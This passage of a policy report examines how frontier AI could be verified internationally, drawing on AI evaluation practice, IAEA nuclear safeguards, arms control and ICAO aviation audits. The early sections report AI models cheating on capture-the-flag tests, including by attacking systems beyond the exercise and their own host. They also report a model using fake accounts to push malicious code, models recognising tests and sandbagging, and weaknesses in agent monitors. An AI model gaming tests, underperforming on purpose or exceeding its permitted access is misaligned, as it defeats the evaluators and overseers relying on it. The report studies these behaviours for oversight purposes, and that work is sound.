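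Inspectors would also need a record of the filters and instructions around a model, because a hash of its weights cannot show which safeguards a product has. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

MIRI expects minimal versions of secure testing to be available soon, but warns that today's AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. It wants the research to start before governments urgently need it. MIRI also worries that in 2026 models are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them, which better security would not fix. An agreement that slowed development might let evaluators catch up.

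### When the model breaks the rules

An enclave suits a fixed list of questions better than a test of AI agents, which need tools, a simulated network and sometimes internet access. Agents can also interfere with the test.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) hides strings of characters, called flags, in simulated computer systems and scores models on whether they find them. In one round, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview cheated least, in 7.8 per cent of attempts, and GPT-5.4 most, in 14.1 per cent. Some looked for answers online, and some attacked systems outside the exercise, including the one hosting the model. AISI treats the rates as minimums because its monitoring software may have missed cases.

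A test score that includes runs where the model cheated can overstate its ability, so inspectors would need a log of each run as well as the total score. Asking the model about cheating would not be enough, because in AISI's experiments the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Tests can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI paused its most dangerous tests. By October it had restricted internet access, started monitoring runs as they happened and resumed most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An international body would need similar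 precautions, and a rule on who pays when its test in one country damages a computer in another.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine frontier models sorted 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. A score of 0.95 means the model would rate a test transcript as more test-like than a real one 95 times in 100.

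Models also raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from a series of pre-release tests that track how easily a monitor, usually another AI model, could catch a model misbehaving by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

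At 96 per cent, testers have almost no cases in which the model appears to have taken the situation for real, so they can hardly check whether it would then behave differently. But a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and the figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour. The figure would also mean less if the model were just as suspicious of ordinary customers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes that comparison for one model, Beam, which mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in real use. Its developer cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

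Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model recognises a test without saying so. In its audits an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the choices safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

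Other research suggests that models often behave more safely when they notice they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that models which mention being tested tend to behave better. It also cites an experiment in which adding such remarks to a model's reasoning or removing them changed how often the model acted covertly. The experiment is the stronger evidence, because a correlation alone might only mean that careful models are also more observant.

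If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour in that test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Rival governments are unlikely to settle such a question if a testing institute and a company that work together cannot.

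Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

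More realistic tests would help, and Anthropic now builds some from records of its own internal work. Testers could also change the model's internal activity directly. Researchers trained one model to add a particular kind of note to its computer code only when it was in a test. When they shifted its internal activity towards the pattern for real use, it added fewer notes. This method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which most developers do not allow. Testers would also have to specify which form of test awareness they looked for. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim can mislead without this detail.

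### Deliberate underperformance

A model passes a test of dangerous abilities by doing badly, so a model that hid its abilities would pass. Researchers call this sandbagging. In late 2025 AISI reported that some models could sandbag when prompted, but that it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that a model might underperform by choice, perhaps to improve its chances of release, or because people told it to, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

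For an international body, the more immediate worry is that people could rig the tests. A government could order a developer to train a model to fail hacking tests and work normally otherwise. The experiment with the coding notes shows that training can make a model behave differently when it is being tested. An enclave would not expose the rigging, because the approved code would have run on the right weights, and the model would really have produced the low score.

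In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One natural check is to train a copy of the model briefly on the test task, since a model that is hiding an ability should improve faster than one that lacks it. This again requires access to the weights.

High scores are much easier to interpret than low ones, because a test can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is harmless. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI stressed that even this result showed only the model's minimum ability.

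### What METR saw at Anthropic

Most outside testers send questions to a model over the internet and read the answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reveals little about how a developer uses its models internally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it examined data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with great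 uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was the most dramatic evidence, but METR considered it very weak because staff answered with little effort and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

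Access to unreleased models changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the released models alone could suggest one sudden jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. METR also read both the public and non-public versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

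Readers cannot check METR's work in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. The company could remove anything not already public. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts model access and computing credits from them.

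### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants this kind of access to become permanent. In September 2026 he proposed that every frontier company give an outside team continuing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) includes the idea among five principles for American legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would also carry out mandatory tests, and that the government could block a model it judged unsafe.

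Two earlier trials were small. In March one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

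Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have a continuous presence at the company, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refused a request would have to explain why. It could redact sensitive details from the evaluators' quarterly reports, but not findings it simply disliked, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board, and in the worst cases to a government. To protect trade secrets, the company could supervise evaluators, limit what they take off the site and make them wait before joining a competitor.

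Placing evaluators inside AI companies would be much harder across borders. American evaluators inside DeepSeek, or Chinese ones inside Anthropic, would see the information that each government most wants to keep from the other. Each country would more likely place its own evaluators in its own companies, and the supervisory body would check a sample of their work, perhaps by repeating tests in an enclave. The body would then depend on governments not to pressure their evaluators.

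China already has some of the necessary legal powers. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, let regulators inspect companies that offer such services to the public. A company must explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how its algorithms work, and must give inspectors technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover the internal use that Amodei wants evaluators to watch. They also do not require regulators to share their findings with anyone abroad.

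### Staff, money and time

National testing institutes began with very different budgets. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, while the US Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. The £27 million that AISI and its partners had raised by February 2026 was for alignment research grants, not for testing models.

AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It often gets models before release but cannot approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

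Tests cost much less to run than to build. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network cost $168, so all 12 attempts would have cost about $2,000 at that price. Building the network took five months, and one model was then capable enough to make it too easy as a test. An international body would have to keep paying people to write new tests, and tests that it shared with many governments might leak and go out of date even sooner.

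Inspecting companies would take still more staff. METR needed 11 weeks to study essentially one question at one company, so one team could cover about four companies a year. A supervisory body would need five such teams to answer that question twice a year at ten companies. Keeping five evaluators permanently at each of the ten would take another 50 people, and none of them would be testing models for hacking or biological risks. Relying on the national institutes and checking their work would be cheaper, but few countries have an institute as experienced as Britain's.

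### What inspectors could check now

Some safety standards require records, which inspectors could examine today if the developer cooperated. Others require an opinion about a model's abilities or behaviour.

| Standard | What inspectors could establish now | What would depend on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model before release | Dates, test logs and the hash of the file | Whether they tested for the right dangers |
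| Evaluators had the agreed access | Which requests the company granted or refused | Whether a refusal was justified |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | That it has the ability, if it scores highly | Whether a low score is genuine |
| The model behaves safely in use | Bad behaviour during tests | How much good behaviour counts if the model recognised the test |
| AI is not speeding up research too much | Test scores, including those of unreleased models | How much of the progress is due to AI |

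Even a numerical standard can depend on judgement. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the company's rate of progress. When it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic decided that the model had not reached this level. It estimated that the model multiplied its rate of progress by 1.88, with a likely range of 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz objected that 32 of the 100 repeated calculations had come out at 2 or higher. The next day, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because the policy also counts the acceleration the company expects from future models. A treaty with such a threshold would have to specify whose estimate counts, whether forecasts count, and how sure inspectors must be before they report that a company has crossed the threshold.

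## What nuclear safeguards and arms control teach

Anyone writing a threshold into an AI treaty has to decide what amount is too much and how quickly inspectors must detect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) settled both questions for nuclear material decades ago by setting quantities in kilograms and deadlines for detection. However, it mainly inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs and checked each other's compliance with arms control treaties, which is closer to what the United States and China would need.

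### How the IAEA checks a declared site

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides each plant into accounting areas. The operator records everything that enters or leaves an area and periodically measures what is inside. Inspectors then check the records, weigh containers and take samples.

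The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
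| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with under 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The less time a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, the more often inspectors have to return. In a July letter, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month. An AI treaty could set deadlines the same way. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 33 days, so a search every three months would come too late, while a cluster of 10,000 would need 11 months. No deadline would work for copied weights, because a thief with enough chips could run them the same day.

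At the end of each accounting period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts with 100 kg, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. Its books show 200 kg, but the operator measures 194 kg, so 6 kg is missing. This need not mean theft, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects the typical error (one standard deviation) at such plants to be about 1 per cent of the plutonium received, or 20 kg here. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, inspectors would need an error of about 2.4 kg. An operator could therefore remove 8 kg, enough for a bomb, and the loss would be well within the normal error.

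Sites that hold only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, are simpler to account for. Their books should balance exactly, and inspectors investigate any difference. A registry of AI chips should balance exactly too, because chips can be counted. Compute has to be estimated, like plutonium in a processing plant, and the errors are much larger. In the earlier accounting example, two reasonable assumptions about chip efficiency gave totals of 56 million and 80 million chip-hours for the same run.

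Because the accounts cannot rule out a small theft at a large plant, the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector measured its contents, and cameras record what happens between visits. This continuity of knowledge means inspectors don't have to remeasure everything at each visit.

The glossary also lists ways to defeat these checks, including false shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies and material that an operator borrows from another plant for an inspection. An operator who had diverted chips could borrow replacements in the same way, so inspectors would have to compare serial numbers or visit several sites at once.

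IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 at over 1,400 facilities, an average of about ten days per facility, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. An AI inspectorate might have fewer sites to visit, since the cited estimate is between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but checking training runs would take longer than counting fuel.

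### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on checking whether states' declarations were true. Iraq had a safeguards agreement but ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared work. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA the job of verifying that Iraq dismantled the programme. IAEA inspectors then found major nuclear activities that Iraq had never declared (Mayhew 2023).

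Some of this work took place at a site the IAEA already knew. KAS's *Additional Protocol Adopted* places the secret programme at the Tuwaitha research centre, where Iraq had concealed it from inspectors. A speaker in a training video by PNNL, a US government laboratory, says the Iraq case showed that reforms had to cover undeclared activities at declared locations. In terms of the four AI tasks set out earlier, the IAEA had checked declared work (1A) but missed extra work at known sites (2A) and hidden sites (2B).

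In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could do part of this under its existing powers, and the Additional Protocol of May 1997 set out the new powers it needed for the rest. States that accept the protocol give inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors now also assess each state as a whole, working out how it could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material and looking for evidence of each route.

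The Additional Protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 137 states with full safeguards agreements had it in force and 45 did not, according to IAEA figures tabulated by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Those 75 states can receive fewer routine inspections, an incentive that an AI treaty could copy.

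### North Korea: a false declaration and no remedy

According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the plutonium and waste that North Korea declared did not match the IAEA's chemical analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA told the United Nations that it could not confirm the declaration. On 9 February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two sites that it suspected of storing nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance.

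A training run leaves nothing comparable to nuclear waste. A chip that has completed a secret run looks the same as one that has not, so a supervisory body would need evidence recorded during the run, such as hashes and power readings.

North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. It continued to obstruct inspectors into 1994, according to an IAEA history on a United Nations site. It left in 2003 under a clause that lets any party withdraw with 90 days' notice, and expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009. VOVWORLD's *Key North Korean nuclear reactor shut down for months* reported shortly after the 2019 Trump–Kim summit in Hanoi that the IAEA was relying mainly on satellite images. An AI treaty with a similar exit clause would let a state leave with the chips and models it had acquired as a member.

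### Iran: how inspectors lose track

The IAEA began investigating undeclared nuclear work in Iran in 2002, according to FDD (2021), an American think tank. By early 2025 it was inspecting Iranian sites almost daily. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

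Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent uranium-235. That stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to verify the stock for 17 months. In a report on 13 November 2026, it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the war and that inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing started.

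IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that the agency has seen no sign of rebuilding at Iran's bombed sites, but that satellites cannot replace access on the ground, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). An image can show a damaged building but not whether anyone has moved the uranium, and satellite images of data centres have the same limitation.

Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran also accuses the IAEA of having helped the attackers, which Grossi rejected (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred from US-bombed sites*). Military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, though this does not show that the findings caused it. The EU (2026) says no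 technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely because Russia and China oppose it.

Governments would remember this if asked to join a chip registry, which would list the locations of their most valuable data centres. Some strategists already propose that states threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this idea to nuclear deterrence. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so a leaked registry would do the most harm to smaller and military sites.

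### Three inspections or seven

The IAEA has little experience of inspecting the two countries that matter most for AI. The United States and China are among the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and the IAEA inspects only selected facilities there, under voluntary agreements. These agreements let a state withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered only ten facilities across the five countries.

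Rivals with nuclear weapons have had to negotiate their own inspections. An article in War on the Rocks, a US security website, describes the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit suspicious sites, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific calculations. The talks failed, partly over other issues, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

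The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a general version of this problem explains why arms control is rare. Each side needs to see enough to judge whether the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. A deal is possible only if each side will allow at least as much access as the other requires. In 1963 the United States required at least seven inspections and the Soviet Union would allow at most three.

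The problem is worst when inspectors must enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian industry, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A frontier data centre is as visible as a silo, but it can house both permitted and forbidden work, as a biotechnology plant can. An inspector checking the size of one training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which buildings serve its military.

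### Measuring one narrow fact

Later treaties reduced the problem by choosing measurements that revealed little beyond whether a state was complying. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. For 13 years, each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. They could check any outgoing load large enough to contain a banned missile, without touring the factory. Fujimoto and Benz describe a harder case. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but their warheads differed. Inspectors could distinguish them by using a radiation detector to measure the neutrons they gave off, without opening the missiles.

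The START treaty of 1991 required the two sides to exchange detailed data about their long-range weapons, which inspectors checked at short notice. Its successor, New START, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, more than twice the number the two sides had failed to agree on in 1963. The inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Governments have also tested a measuring method together before relying on it. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to determine whether an underground nuclear test had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set by their 1974 treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion. Two years later the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force.

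No rival government is taking part in the AI pilots of 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries might develop verification methods that both trust. An experiment modelled on the 1988 US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment could let each side's engineers attach their own meters and network taps to a small cluster in the other country. The visitors would estimate the size of a training run, and the host would then reveal the true figure, which it had committed to beforehand with a hash.

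The access problem is hardest with warheads, because an inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead but its owner cannot reveal how it is built. Engineers have therefore designed sealed boxes, called information barriers, that measure the object's radiation, compare the result with a stored reference and show the inspector only a green or red light. The owner may worry that the box secretly records the design, and the inspector may worry that it always shows green. To reassure both, engineers can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. Britain and Norway built a prototype together, but no treaty has yet relied on such a device to confirm a warhead.

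The trusted cluster described earlier applies the same idea to training runs, but its advanced AI chips are much harder to trust than the simple processor in a warhead detector.

AI monitoring would need what *War on the Rocks* calls "filterability." Inspectors would have to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side would have to be able to confirm what they had collected and kept. Nobody knows whether this is possible against a state. Better AI also makes leaks worse, because the software that detects a forbidden run can also infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's chip shortages from harmless-looking reports. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping old records so that inspectors can re-examine them with better tests, but this would also give a rival's future software more to analyze.

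### Uranium and chips compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
| Conserved quantity | Missing material leaves a gap in the accounts | True of chips, but not of copied weights |
| Signature | Radiation, and particles that last for years | Heat and electricity use while the chips run |
| Dual use | Enrichment level separates most reactor fuel from bomb material | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work |
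| Pace | Weapons developed over decades | Models and algorithms change within months |
| Ownership | Governments built the weapons | Private companies build the models |

Nuclear inspectors can use a uranium stock's enrichment level to judge how close it is to weapons grade. Iran's Bushehr power reactor uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent, so a stock at 60 per cent is suspicious in itself. AI has no comparable scale, because nothing about a chip shows how close its owner is to having a dangerous model.

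The difference in pace may be the most damaging. The IAEA took six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 1.4 × 10^23 six years later, which around 50 H100s could do in 90 days. If a supervisory body took as long as the IAEA to reform, its rules would no longer cover the models they were written for.

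Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that competing companies may undervalue national interests. But nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for protecting commercial secrets. A state can ask the IAEA to set up a special accounting area around a sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the process itself.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

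In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses the supply chain to support the comparison between AI and nuclear controls. The dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Frontier training also needs huge, expensive sites, so an agency could concentrate on five to ten companies.

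Belfield would copy the nuclear bargain as well as the inspections. Under the NPT, states accept safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would let states import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their national AI rules. The agency would also promote research and share its benefits, which would give poorer countries a reason to join.

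This offer would appeal most to countries such as Malaysia, which host data centres full of imported chips. It would matter less to China, which makes a growing share of its own chips, and hardly at all to the United States, whose companies design the best ones. Belfield also concedes that the case would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if algorithms or distributed training improved greatly. Both have advanced since 2024, as Anthropic's modest training runs and the volunteers' Covenant-72B showed. These advances weaken the argument, but it still stands because training at the frontier still takes thousands of chips.

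Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the comparison between nuclear and AI inspection fails because of what inspectors can measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, and they do not have to be as capable as the people they inspect. But AI evaluators cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Rost concludes that an "IAEA for AI" that did not solve this problem would copy the agency's structure but lack the physical evidence that makes it work.

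One reply to Rost is that a treaty can limit compute instead of abilities, which would again give inspectors chips to count and buildings to visit. This is only a partial answer, because compute is a poor guide to danger and becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. Another reply is that the IAEA cannot prove a negative either. It concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use because it has found no indication otherwise, and Iraq showed that this can mean little when inspectors look only where the state invites them. But testing a uranium sample does not change its composition, while some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

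## What aviation oversight teaches

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum safety standards for civil flying, audits governments to see whether each can police its own airlines, airports and aircraft makers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using ICAO's approach for AI. Countries such as the United States and China would each inspect their own laboratories, and an international body would judge how well they did it. Companies would not need to reveal their secrets to foreigners. But every other country would have to trust the home regulator, and aviation shows how that trust can fail.

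### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO has run its audit programme since 1999 and had audited 187 of its 193 member states by the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The auditors work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in those years, and ask for evidence on each. They skip questions that don't apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that makes no aircraft. The score, called effective implementation, is the share of the remaining questions on which the evidence satisfies them:

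effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that satisfies the auditors on 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70 per cent. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average in 2025 was 69 per cent. Every question counts equally, so a missing training record lowers the score as much as a missing inspection. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score from the questions that matter most for safety.

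The questions cover eight "critical elements" of an oversight system. The table gives the average scores of 159 states and, in the last column, what each element might mean for an AI regulator.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | A legal right to enter laboratories and data centres |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | Written compute thresholds and test requirements |
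| A funded authority | 60.8% | 72.6% | An AI regulator with its own budget |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | People who can test a frontier model |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | Test suites and secure computers |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | Checks before training or release |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | Inspections after release |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | Follow-up and penalties |

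States have improved much more at setting up aviation oversight systems than at using them. Scores on the first five elements, which cover setup, rose by almost 10 points on average, while scores on the last three, which cover use, rose by only 2 to 5. An international AI body that looked mainly at laws and budgets would overestimate how well states' oversight works.

Scores can change quickly in either direction. Nigeria's rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026, when an ICAO team returned to check its corrections, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Across 89 repeat audits in the ten years to 2024, scores rose in 50, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. Fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, but ICAO also credits better technology and other measures, so it is unclear how much the audits contributed.

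If a government's oversight is seriously deficient, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *USOAP Results* explains that this doesn't mean any particular airline is unsafe. ICAO gives the detailed findings to all its members so that they can protect their own passengers. The public can look up each country's scores by subject.

ICAO's audit programme is slow. In 2025 it carried out 20 audits and other checks, recorded 2,862 failings and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). It postponed seven more activities. At 20 a year, ICAO would need almost ten years to visit every member once, and the official who runs the programme wants to explore time limits on old results. AI models change within months, so a supervisory body could not rely on a government's certificate for nearly that long.

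### Which government answers for an aircraft

Aviation law makes a particular government responsible for each part of a flight's safety. Suppose an Ethiopian airline flies an American-designed jet that a leasing company has registered in Ireland. The United States, as the state of design, approves the aircraft type and must warn other countries about faults found later. Ireland, the state of registry, certifies that this jet is fit to fly. Ethiopia, the state of the operator, licenses the airline and checks how it trains crews and maintains its fleet.

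Governments accept each other's certificates if the certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards. Trager and colleagues note that China has written that rule into its civil aviation law. A government can hand some of its tasks to another state or a regional organisation, but ICAO still holds that government responsible for them.

A similar division might suit a model that a Chinese company trains on rented chips in Malaysia and a Brazilian firm sells. China would approve the model, Malaysia would be responsible for the data centre, and Brazil would make sure the firm kept the safeguards in place. This would not work for models with published weights, because they can have thousands of copies that no government has registered, whereas an aircraft can have only one registration at a time.

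### How other countries enforce the standards

ICAO's standards have force because large countries can close their markets to airlines from states that fall short. ICAO itself cannot ground an airline or fine a government.

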